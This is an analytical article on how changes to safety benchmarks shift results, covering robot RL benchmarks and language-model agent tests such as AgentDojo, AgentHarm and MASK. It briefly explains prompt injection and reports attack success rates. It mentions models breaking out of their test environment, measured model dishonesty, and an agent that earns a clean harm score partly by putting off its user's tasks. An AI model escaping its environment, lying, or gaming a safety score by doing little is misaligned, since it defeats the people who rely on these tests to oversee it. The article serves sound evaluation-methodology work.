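# How undisclosed benchmark modifications distort claims about safe agent behavior

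## What a safety score measures and what can be changed

A safety benchmark for AI agents is a published set of tasks with a rule for scoring how often an agent does something harmful while working on them. Developers and researchers run systems on these benchmarks and cite the scores as evidence that a system is safe, or safer than another one. The score depends on both the system and how the testers set up the benchmark. An undisclosed modification is a change from the benchmark's published version that a reader cannot learn about from the testers' report or its appendix.

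Grok 4, a language model from xAI, has two very different scores on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. (In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read while working.) xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 2%. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a rate of 76.8% on 27 AgentDojo tasks, using the researchers' own attacks and agent program. Both numbers may be correct. xAI tested the model with a protective system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's words. But the card does not specify the attack or the benchmark version, so a reader cannot rerun xAI's test or work out how much of the gap comes from the prompt, the attacks or the program around the model.

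In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on benchmarks of every kind, and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so there is usually no second score to check against. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 51.9% of cases.

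### The constrained decision problem

The clearest definition of a safety score comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. Write π for the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and let r and c be the reward and the cost at each of the T steps of an episode, one run from start to finish. The problem is then:

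maximize R(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to C(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit, the highest average cost per episode at which a policy still counts as safe. A person has to pick d because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for setting a limit on cost instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every harmful step. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The right penalty for a desired level of safety can't be calculated before training, whereas a limit states the requirement directly. The Lagrangian method, a common way of solving the constrained problem, also uses a penalty, but adjusts it during training. The algorithm maximizes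 R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ rises while the cost C(π) is over the limit d and falls while it is under.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. A policy with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25, so it meets a limit of 25, although it would fail if the limit applied to every episode.

### Safety Gym and its scoring rule

Ray and colleagues, all at OpenAI, released a benchmark called Safety Gym with that paper. Researchers had been using different environments and evaluation procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. Most later work followed Safety Gym's pattern.

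Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each can attempt three tasks. In Goal the robot drives to a series of positions, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it moves a box to a series of positions. The robot must avoid things such as hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Each pairing of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many, so levels 1 and 2 provide eighteen environments for measuring safety. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

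Small details are part of a benchmark's definition. At level 1 of the Goal task, the robot can hit the single vase without penalty, but at level 2 hitting vases is penalized. Anyone who turned on the penalty at level 1 would be running a different benchmark under the same name.

Ray and colleagues took three measurements:

- the final return, which is the average total reward per episode;
- the final cost, which is the average total cost per episode, the quantity that d limits;
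- the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs over the whole of training divided by the number of steps.

They included the cost rate because a robot that trains in the real world does real damage while it learns. In their experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and d was 25, so a policy passed if on average at most 2.5% of its steps were unsafe. The matching cost rate was 0.025. They conceded that a training run that swings between safe and unsafe behavior can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

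Under their ranking rule, any policy over the limit ranks below any policy within it, whatever reward either one earns. Of two equally trained policies within the limit, one is better if it improves on either return or cost rate and does no worse on the other. The rule is looser for whole algorithms, whose average violation across many environments should be zero "or within noise of zero". Whoever writes the paper then has to judge how much noise to allow.

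Safety Gym also leaves the cost limit, d, open. Ray and colleagues left that choice to the system's designer and used 25 in their own experiments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in the same tradition, also counts a policy as safe when its cost per episode stays below 25. In some CRAX environments, though, the cost grows with how far the robot strays into a hazard, so a total of 25 need not mean 25 unsafe steps.

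Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *Safety-Gymnasium*, the direct successor to Safety Gym, after the software linking the original to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates in 2021. They replaced that link, added robots and tasks, and adjusted the Point and Car models, which had been oscillating too much as they ran. These repairs were sensible, but they mean that researchers shouldn't compare Point scores across the two suites and credit the difference to the algorithm.

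### The parts of a language-model agent test

Tests of language-model agents have recognizable parts, though no single formula like the one above. One part is the model itself. Another is the scaffold (many papers call it a harness), the program around the model that gives it tools, splits up its task and controls when it stops. The environment is whatever the agent can act on, such as a simulated bank account or inbox. The task set is what the agent has to do, along with any attacks it faces. The grader is the code, model or person that determines whether an action counts as safe or successful.

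*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having four groups of tasks, set in banking, Slack, travel and a workspace. Each test episode pairs a user's legitimate request with a malicious goal that an attacker has planted. Code then inspects the final state of the environment and the agent's tool calls to check whether the attacker's goal came about. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request from its own user, and it uses another language model as the grader. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), this grader, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, uses a rubric written for the task to give a score between 0 and 1, while a separate refusal judge checks all the agent's messages for a refusal.

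People usually quote a safety score as a property of the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the score belongs to the model and the scaffold together, and that a report should identify both. Its most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models had broken out of their test environment in July 2026. OpenAI afterwards developed a test that measures how prone its models are to break into systems outside their task. With the same family of models, that measured tendency could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research setup with the scaffold and system prompt of its products. That ratio holds for one test and is not a general multiplier.

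### Where a researcher can change something

Some of the choices in the table below apply only to training. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. A baseline is an existing method that a new one is compared with. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run.

| Point of change | Constrained reinforcement learning | Language-model agents |
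|---|---|---|
| System under test | hyperparameters, length of training | model version, reasoning mode, system prompt |
| Scaffold | usually none | tools, agent loop, stopping rule |
| Environment | robot physics, layout, what incurs a cost | simulated accounts, data, network access |
| Task set | which robots, tasks and levels | which tasks, which attacks, how many attempts |
| Scoring | cost limit, measure of cost | grader, its instructions, its rubric |
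| Comparison | tuning of the baselines | scores rerun or copied from elsewhere |
| Reporting | which seeds | which runs and which measures |

Each of these can change a result substantially. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 14% of AgentHarm's harmful requests when it reasoned before replying and 4% when it did not. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in AgentDojo succeeded 0.8% of the time when the attacker pursued a fixed goal and 13.7% of the time when the goal was a wrong result close to the user's own task. The choice of goal also affected comparisons between models. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 both succeeded 0.7% of the time with the fixed goal, but 3.4% and 13.1% of the time, respectively, with the goal close to the user's task.

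The grader matters about as much. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), two language models judged the same scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes was 46.0% according to Claude Opus 5 and 23.6% according to GPT-5.6. Requiring both judges to agree lowered the rate to 19.6%, and accepting either one's verdict raised it to 50.0%. All four rates are defensible. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that changing the wording of the judge's instructions can shift a safety score by 24 percentage points, even with the same judge model. It concludes that such disagreement shows a benchmark is under-specified, and that human labels are needed to show which version is inaccurate.

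Comparisons add another problem because the other model's score often comes from someone else's test. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on openly released language models, found that 22 took some or all comparison scores from other reports and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. Copying is sometimes unavoidable because not every model is available to run, but readers then need to know which scores were copied.

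Psychologists call this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the defensible choices in running and analyzing a study that someone can vary until a wanted result appears. This can happen without cheating. A researcher who sees a bad score, suspects the grader, fixes it and stops there has made a reasonable decision, but probably would not have looked for a fault after a good score. Suppose that an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of passing any one version of a test by luck. Over twenty independent versions, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real versions of a test overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above the 5% that a reader who sees only the published version would assume.

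### Four levels of disclosure

Researchers can describe a change in the main text, where anyone who reads the report will see it, as Ji and colleagues did with their new Point and Car models.

A paper may also disclose a benchmark change only in an appendix. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defense against prompt injection, describes its change to AgentDojo there. With the default system prompt, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had succeeded, but the transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were vague. The researchers therefore used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. This made attacks easier to observe, and without it the defense would have had no successful attacks to prevent. A reader could mistake the resulting score for a standard AgentDojo result, even though the paper disclosed the change.

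Other details are visible only in the code. Ray and colleagues gave the default cost function in their paper and referred readers to the code for the ways a user can reconfigure it. That is normal for software, but if a later team changed one of those settings and published its code without mentioning the change in its paper, few readers would notice.

Finally, a change may not be visible anywhere. xAI did not specify the attack behind Grok 4's 2% in the model card. It may well have run AgentDojo as published, without any modification, but an outsider cannot tell. This omission matters more when later cards are compared. The attack success rate was 5% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode and 33% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). On AgentHarm, the figure rose from 14% to 30%, while its label changed from "answer rate" to "violation rate". Concluding that the models became less safe requires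 assuming that the attacks, prompts and counting rule stayed the same.

A change is undisclosed if it appears only in the code or nowhere at all. Whether someone made a change, whether the reader could have known about it, and whether it made the result look better are separate questions, and evidence on one is not evidence on the others.

### Legitimate changes and broken comparisons

Full disclosure does not make two scores comparable. MASK tests honesty by establishing what a model believes, then checking whether the model will contradict that belief under pressure. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports 0.67% on a version named MASK-Rectified, and a footnote explains that xAI no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. There is a decent argument for this change, because a model that plays along with a role may not be asserting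 anything. One MASK question, for example, casts the model as a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo and has a tourist ask about living woolly mammoths. But the card gives no score under the original grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 43% comes from better behavior and how much from the new rule. MASK scores can also come from different question sets. The public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK* uses 500 private questions, while xAI tested Grok 4 on a set of 1,000.

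The Grok 4.5 card also includes coding results in which two models swap ranks. On version 1.0 of the benchmark DeepSWE, with each developer's own scaffold, Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.8%. On version 1.1, with one common scaffold, Opus scored 59.8% and Grok 53.0%. xAI published both results and named both setups. Because the version and the scaffold changed together, readers cannot tell from these results which change reversed the order.

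Smaller tests have the same effect. Ray and colleagues recommended a set of six environments to researchers who could not run all eighteen, and the same Lagrangian method had a normalized return of 0.565 on the six and 0.331 on the eighteen.

### Why safety claims are exposed

A safety claim often depends on a pass mark, so a small shift in the score can change the verdict, whereas a small shift in a reward score usually makes the result only slightly better or worse. Under Safety Gym's rule, a policy with an average cost of 24.9 outranks every policy at 25.1, so a change of 0.2 unsafe steps per thousand can move a method from the bottom group to the top one.

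Companies have also set pass marks. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a rule xAI adopted in August 2025, under which a model could be released if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%. Grok 4 passed by seven points, with a rate of 43%. On other safety tests, the wording of a grader's instructions has shifted scores by 24 points, which would be more than enough to reverse that result. A score of 0.67% would still pass after such a shift, so the margin is more informative than the fact that a model passed. According to the same post, xAI released its next model, Grok Code Fast 1, despite a rate of 71.9%, reasoning that people would use it for coding, and by July 2026 the company was describing its MASK score as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

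An agent can also get a low harm score by doing little. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect record under AgentDojo's default prompt partly because it put off the user's own tasks. In Safety Gym's Doggo environments, one constrained method stayed close to the cost limit with a normalized return of 0.0, and the ranking rule places a useless policy within the limit above a capable one just over it. Any modification that makes an agent less capable, such as removing a tool or shortening the time allowed, can therefore look like a safety improvement unless the report gives the agent's success at ordinary tasks beside its harm score.

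## Changes to the environment in constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, a safety result depends on reward and cost, and the environment produces both. Changing the environment can therefore change either or both, even if the algorithm stays the same. Such changes are often legitimate. Ray and colleagues, for example, released Safety Gym with tools for building new environments, including combinations of hazards that the eighteen standard environments lack.

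### What the agent can sense

A robot in Safety Gym detects objects with a simulated lidar, a sensor that reports how close things are in each direction. The standard version divides the surroundings into 16 directions, or bins, and registers only the center of each object, so the robot can't tell where an object's edges are. A sharper sensor should lower the cost of any algorithm that can use it, because a robot can only avoid what it can detect. It may also raise the reward, since a robot that knows where the edges are can take a shorter path between objects.

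In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) replaced this lidar. Their method trains one policy to propose the action expected to earn the most reward and another, the safety editor, to adjust that action if it looks unsafe. They wanted no more than one unsafe step in 2,000, fifty times stricter than Safety Gym's one in 40. They found the standard lidar too coarse for that, since a robot with blind spots can't reliably avoid touching things. They gave their robots a 64-bin lidar that traces rays to the surfaces of objects. They describe and explain the change in the main text, and published the code for their customized environments.

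All the methods in the main comparison ran in the customized environments, so the new sensor gave the safety editor no obvious advantage. Each method's score is its reward divided by the reward an unconstrained algorithm earned, with a reduction if the method exceeds the limit. On average over fourteen tasks, twelve of them from Safety Gym, the safety editor scored 1.10, the best baseline 0.67 and a standard Lagrangian method 0.04. The Lagrangian method's low score is weak evidence of how it performs on the ordinary benchmark, where it can meet the ordinary limit.

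Yu and colleagues anticipated this problem and also ran their method on one unmodified task, the first level of Point Goal. It earned a reward of about 27 after 10 million steps. Published rewards for the same task were 13 and 17 for the two Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested, and 23 for a later one. All of these methods met the limit. Readers can compare this result with the rest of the literature, although it covers only one of the twelve Safety Gym tasks, with four seeds, and the competing scores come from other people's papers.

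Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, changed the sensors to suit their model-based agent, which learns to predict what the environment will do next and plans with those predictions. They dropped some noisy readings, such as the vertical axis of the accelerometer, and replaced the lidar with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, which are easier for a predictive model to learn from. They disclose these changes in an appendix but don't say whether their model-free baselines, which learn without such predictions, received the same inputs.

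That gap matters for only one of their two main results. They first compare their planner with two simpler planners that use the same learned models. In the first 10,000 training steps of the easier Point Goal task, their planner violated the constraint 16 times, while the other two violated it 184 and 169 times. All three planners used the same sensors, so the sensors can't explain this difference.

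The other result is that the planners needed far less experience, converging on that task after about 10,000 steps while a Lagrangian method needed 4 million. Liu and colleagues call this 40 times more efficient, but their step counts give 400. If the Lagrangian method had to work from lidar readings while the planners had exact coordinates, the difference in sensors explains some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, but a reader can't tell how much.

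### Which obstacles are present

Removing an obstacle eliminates the cost of hitting it. It often also raises the reward, because the agent no longer has to drive around the obstacle or spend training time learning to do so. An easier environment can therefore make an agent look both safer and more capable.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, tested a method that sorts an agent's past episodes into good and bad, then trains the agent to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad. In the main text, they report that it beat existing methods in all six Safety Gym environments they used, and they single out the two Button tasks as very challenging. In an appendix, they state that they removed the moving obstacles from the car robot's Button task, and the pillar from its Push task, to make training easier.

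So they disclosed the change, but someone who read only the main text would assume these were the standard tasks. There is no sign that the change favored their method, which also led in the four environments that kept all their obstacles. The easier tasks still tested safety, because an unconstrained algorithm exceeded the limit by a wide margin in every environment. The paper lacks a run with the obstacles left in, which a reader would need to compare the two car scores with those from other papers.

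Running an unconstrained algorithm is a good check on any modified environment. Ray and colleagues did this to show that Safety Gym's tasks are not trivially safe. Tomilin and colleagues did the same for CRAX and found that an agent that ignored cost still finished within the limit on two level 1 tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, so meeting the limit on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works.

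CRAX also suggests how much obstacles can affect a ranking. Level 1 of its Point Goal task has twelve hazards that the robot can drive through at a cost. Level 2 has eight of these hazards, eight solid ones, and smaller goals. At level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3, the highest reward of any method within the cost limit of 25. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, earned 37.2 but slightly exceeded the limit with a cost of 25.1. At level 2, FOCOPS met the limit and earned 73.3, more than four times PPO-Lagrangian's 16.7.

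### Episode length and early termination

Safety Gym's limit applies to the total cost of an episode, which depends on the episode's length. If an agent is unsafe on a share p of its steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, its average cost over T steps is p × T. An agent that is unsafe on 4% of its steps has an average cost of 40 over 1,000 steps and fails at a limit of 25. In a 500-step episode, the same agent has an average cost of 20 and passes, although it is still unsafe on 4% of its steps. Its reward would probably also fall by about half, but someone who checks only whether it met the limit would miss that.

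An agent passes when p ≤ d/T, where p is the share of unsafe steps, d is the limit and T is the episode length. Halving the episode length therefore doubles the share of unsafe steps allowed. Episode lengths vary this much in practice. Tomilin and colleagues list four lengths for CRAX in an appendix, all with a limit of 25. The table applies this calculation to each length.

| Steps per episode | CRAX tasks | Cost if 4% of steps are unsafe | Result | Unsafe steps allowed |
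|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Reach | 8 | pass | 12.5% |
| 500 | Lift | 20 | pass | 5% |
| 1,000 | Goal, Circle, Height | 40 | fail | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | Push, Pathway, Velocity | 80 | fail | 1.25% |

The same limit is therefore ten times stricter per step in Push than in Reach. The percentages are exact only where an unsafe step has a cost of 1, which isn't true of every CRAX task. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between algorithms on the same task, but it matters if someone shortens a task and keeps the limit, or reads "cost below 25" as the same standard everywhere.

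An episode can also end early because of something the agent does. Yu and colleagues explain in an appendix that they ended the episode when the robot reached its goal, instead of setting a new goal. A fast robot then has fewer steps in which to hit anything, and that alone would lower its total violations per episode. But they measured violations per step, which removes most of the distortion.

Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, ended training episodes at the first violation. If each violation costs 1, an episode's cost then can't exceed 1, so any policy would satisfy a limit of 25. The agent that is unsafe on 4% of its steps would last 25 steps on average (1/0.04) if each step carried the same independent risk, and it would almost always finish with a cost of 1. Honari and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting how often episodes ended in a violation,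 and they state the rule in the main text. Their figures still can't be converted into Safety Gym costs, because nobody knows how many more violations would have followed the first.

Ending an episode early when the agent violates a constraint also changes what the agent learns. If each step gives positive reward, termination deprives the agent of later rewards, which acts as an extra penalty for unsafe behavior. If each step gives negative reward, termination spares the agent further negative reward, so it may learn to cause a violation on purpose.

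Robots that can fall over pose a related problem. In CRAX, a fall ends the episode, so a robot that fell at once would have very little time to accumulate cost. Tomilin and colleagues add a cost for falling in the Pathway task, which makes falls count in the safety score.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds terms to the reward to guide the agent, such as a small bonus for moving toward a goal. If one of these terms discourages unsafe behavior, the reward partly duplicates the cost, and even an algorithm that ignores the cost may look fairly safe. Removing such a term makes the test harder and shows more clearly what the safety method contributes.

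Honari and colleagues removed the safety-related shaping from Humanoid-Velocity, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated humanoid has to move forward within a speed limit. They say in the main text that they did this to see the algorithms' safety performance better. Their own method, Meta SAC-Lag, which adjusts its safety threshold during training, performed worse than a plain Lagrangian baseline with a hand-tuned threshold. Meta SAC-Lag had a return of 813 and a violation rate of 0.49, compared with 956 and 0.42 for the baseline. They report no results with the shaping left in, so the size of its effect is unknown.

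In another of their experiments, a robot arm had to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup without colliding with anything. In some versions the reward penalized acceleration, and in one of these it also penalized spilling. In another version the reward penalized neither, and a spill counted only as a constraint violation. Shaping the reward tended to raise the success rate, while treating spills as violations made the arm's movement smoother. Whether a designer puts a safety concern into the reward or the constraint can thus change the behavior the agent learns.

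The researchers disclosed all of the changes described so far, some of them in appendices, so these cases can't show how common undisclosed modifications are. Someone who reads only the papers will find only the changes they mention. To find the others, they would have to compare the released code with both the paper and the version of the benchmark that the researchers started from.

### New simulators and new versions

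A port is a rewrite of an environment for a different simulator or software library. It may keep the name and the task while changing details that affect a learning algorithm.

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) studies two standard versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. One is from OpenAI Gym and the other is from the DeepMind Control Suite, and both use the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the DeepMind version, the robot's torso has an extra link, which adds a joint to control, and the reward for each step is between 0 and 1. The Gym version ends an episode when the robot falls, but the DeepMind version always runs for 1,000 steps and gives a fallen robot no reward for the rest of the episode.

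Voelcker and colleagues chose four algorithms that had first been published with results on the Gym version of Hopper. They ran the three that learn from reward with 30 seeds on the Gym version, DeepMind's version, and the Gym version without early termination. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free algorithm, solved the Gym version but struggled with DeepMind's. The two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but ranked below it on DeepMind's, where they earned no reward at all. The ranking of the algorithms therefore depended on which version a researcher used.

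The third version removed early termination from Gym's Hopper to test whether it explained the poor results on DeepMind's. SAC and ALM earned about as much in Gym without termination as they had with it, so termination can't be the main reason they did poorly on DeepMind's version. MBPO did struggle without termination. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra joint from that of the different reward, so we don't know which of them accounts for the rest. It also doesn't show that model-based methods in general can't handle DeepMind's version, because TD-MPC2, which is also model-based, does well there.

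The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward and tries to learn a set of behaviors that are easy to tell apart. Voelcker and colleagues compared these behaviors by eye. In DIAYN's original results on the Gym version, the robot had learned a variety of movements. On DeepMind's version, it moved straight into one of several fixed poses and stayed there. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of early termination, since lying still in a distinctive position is an easy way to be recognizable if falling doesn't end the episode. This explanation is convincing given DIAYN's objective, although the robot's body also differed between the two versions.

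Voelcker and colleagues argue that both versions are supposed to represent the same robot with the same goal, so an algorithm that is good at one should be good at the other. This is their response to the objection that robots with different joints are simply different tasks, which would make different results unsurprising. Their experiment measured reward and had no cost signal, but it is still relevant to safety benchmarks because they also use reward. There is no obvious reason why cost results should change less than reward results when an environment is ported.

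Tomilin and colleagues checked one of their own ports more directly. Ant Velocity, in which a four-legged robot must move forward within a speed limit, exists in both Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on each version for 2 million steps with ten seeds, matching the speed limit, cost limit and episode length. In both versions, the reward ended close to 3,000 and the cost oscillated around 25.

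In CRAX, the reward leveled off after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost overshot the limit by less. The two simulators handle physical contact differently, and the two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian differ in network size, default settings and how they keep actions within bounds. A careful port can therefore preserve the final score and still change how fast an agent learns. Stopping both runs at 1 million steps would have made the same algorithm look better in CRAX.

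Ant Velocity was also a favorable case, because a standard robot and a single speed limit define the whole task. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made Goal and Push harder than the originals, with more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena. They warn in the same appendix that scores on these tasks cannot be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

Names can obscure such differences. Hoang and colleagues call their environments Safety Gym but cite both Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Their task names, such as SafetyPointGoal1-v0, come from Safety-Gymnasium, which adjusted the Point and Car robots.

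### The reversal of Constrained Policy Optimization

A safety ranking can also change when researchers move to a harder benchmark, even if no one modifies an existing one. This happened to Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that Joshua Achiam and three co-authors introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then looks for the one that most improves reward and should keep the cost within the limit.

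The 2017 paper reported that CPO kept costs close to the limit on simulated robots. In one of its tasks, Circle, a robot earns reward for moving around a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. Hoang and colleagues, who used the same kind of task, consider it easier than Safety Gym because the constraint is the same in every episode. According to Ray and colleagues, the 2017 paper compared methods qualitatively, by looking at learning curves and favoring methods with fewer or smaller spikes over the limit.

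Achiam also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper two years later, in which CPO did badly. Its normalized violation was 0.593, where 0 means a method is within the cost limit and 1 is the excess cost of an algorithm that ignores cost. Two Lagrangian methods had violations of 0.026 and 0.018. They earned far less reward than CPO, but Safety Gym's ranking rule puts meeting the limit first. Ray and colleagues called the result surprising.

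Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in CPO's estimates may be the cause, since its updates rely on approximations of how reward and cost will change. How CPO sets its penalty on cost may add to the problem. It calculates the penalty from scratch at each update, so if it underestimates the cost every time, the calculation doesn't correct for earlier errors. A Lagrangian multiplier carries over from one update to the next, which allows it to correct for them.

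The harder tasks are another possible explanation, and both could be true. Safety Gym's changing layouts plausibly make it harder to estimate how an update will affect cost. But the baselines and how violations were measured also changed between the two papers, so we can't tell from the papers alone whether the environments caused the reversal. A faulty implementation seems less likely, because Hoang and colleagues pointed to a separate library, OmniSafe, for their version of CPO, and PPO-Lagrangian was second only to their own method overall in their tests.

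### How rankings vary within CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues' results show that the ranking of newer methods also changes between environments, though they didn't test CPO. They compared seven methods that account for cost and one that ignores it on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In each of the 24 combinations, the winner was the method with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when a policy exceeds the limit, won eight times, FOCOPS six times and PPO-Lagrangian twice.

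The choice of tasks affects which algorithm looks best. FOCOPS had the highest reward within the limit at all three levels of Push. In the first level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, it earned 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O. A team that tested only on Push would recommend FOCOPS, which it would have rejected if it had tested only on Pathway.

The ranking also depends on how performance is judged. Tomilin and colleagues describe P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest methods, but P3O met the cost limit in 71% of the environments and FOCOPS in 83%, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in 96%. In the one environment where PPO-Lagrangian failed, its cost was 25.3. By Safety Gym's rule for whole algorithms, which allows for noise, PPO-Lagrangian has the best claim to first place, despite its low rewards.

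## The cost limit and the measure of safety

With a cost limit of 26 instead of 25, PPO-Lagrangian would have passed in all 24 CRAX environments, and FOCOPS would have passed the first level of Point Goal, where it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. These verdicts could change without retraining a robot or altering an environment, because they depend on where researchers set the limit and how they count and summarize the cost.

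### Where the limit of 25 comes from

Ray and colleagues gave no reason for using a limit of 25 in their Safety Gym experiments. They argued more generally that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit corresponds to that point. If 25 is that point, a robot that spends 25 steps of each episode in hazards should be about as safe as one that spends none. The lack of a justification hardly matters when comparing algorithms in simulation, where the limit only needs to be demanding and achievable, but it makes the limit a weak basis for calling a robot safe.

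A cost limit of 25 has since become a convention. Tomilin and colleagues made it the default in CRAX. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) call 25 the "native cost limit" of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks they use, as if it came with the environments. The convention is useful because a team that keeps to 25 can't have picked the limit to suit its own method.

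Even with a fixed limit, "safe" can describe quite different results. Milosevic and colleagues propose two methods, and neither met the limit on a Point Goal task after 1 million training steps. After 3 million, one did, with a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4, and they call it feasible. If the 11.4 is a standard deviation across training runs, as it is in the paper's walking experiments, some runs probably ended above the limit of 25.

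Tomilin and colleagues tested how much the limit matters by training PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each limit, but tightening it by 10 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it by 10 increased reward. Readers therefore can't directly compare rewards from papers that use different limits. The test covered only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the limit changes which algorithm performs best.

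Another of their experiments suggests that it can. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds the same kind of adjustable penalty to soft actor-critic. On Point Goal, both met the limit of 25 and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward, so it ranked first. But it used most of the permitted cost, while SAC-Lagrangian's cost was 5.4. With a limit of 10, the same SAC-Lagrangian policy would pass and the same PPO-Lagrangian policy would fail.

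Judging PPO-Lagrangian unsafe for exceeding a cost limit of 10 would be a little unfair, because it was trained toward a limit of 25 and might well have met the lower one if it had been trained toward that. Changing the limit after training reclassifies existing policies, while changing it before training produces new ones, so readers need to know when the limit was changed.

### Counting the cost of a step

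Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, along with a combined cost. The combined cost can be either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator, which is 1 if any of them is above zero. The standard environments use the indicator. If a robot touches two hazards in one step, the combined cost is 2 with the sum and 1 with the indicator.

This difference can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a robot touches at least one hazard on 20 steps of an episode, and on 8 of those steps it touches two at once. If the cost limit is 25, the robot passes with the indicator, which gives a cost of 20, but fails with the sum, which gives 28. The sum reflects that hitting two hazards is worse than hitting one. The indicator is easier to interpret, because dividing it by the length of the episode gives the share of unsafe steps.

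CRAX sums costs over hazards in its Goal and Push tasks. For round hazards that the robot can drive through, the cost is proportional to 1 − x/r, where x is the robot's distance from the hazard's center and r is the hazard's radius, so it rises from 0 at the edge to its maximum at the center. The Pathway task squares this quantity. The table compares four counting rules, with all weights set to 1 for illustration.

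| What happens in one step | Indicator | Sum of contacts | Depth | Depth squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is a tenth of the way into one hazard | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The robot is halfway to the center of one hazard | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The robot is halfway to the centers of two overlapping hazards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot that only grazes hazards could do so for 25 steps under the indicator, 250 under the depth rule and 2,500 under the squared rule without exceeding a limit of 25. Depth rules make sense if shallow contact is less dangerous than deep contact. If any contact would break something, they greatly understate the harm, and training will teach the robot that grazing hazards brings almost no penalty.

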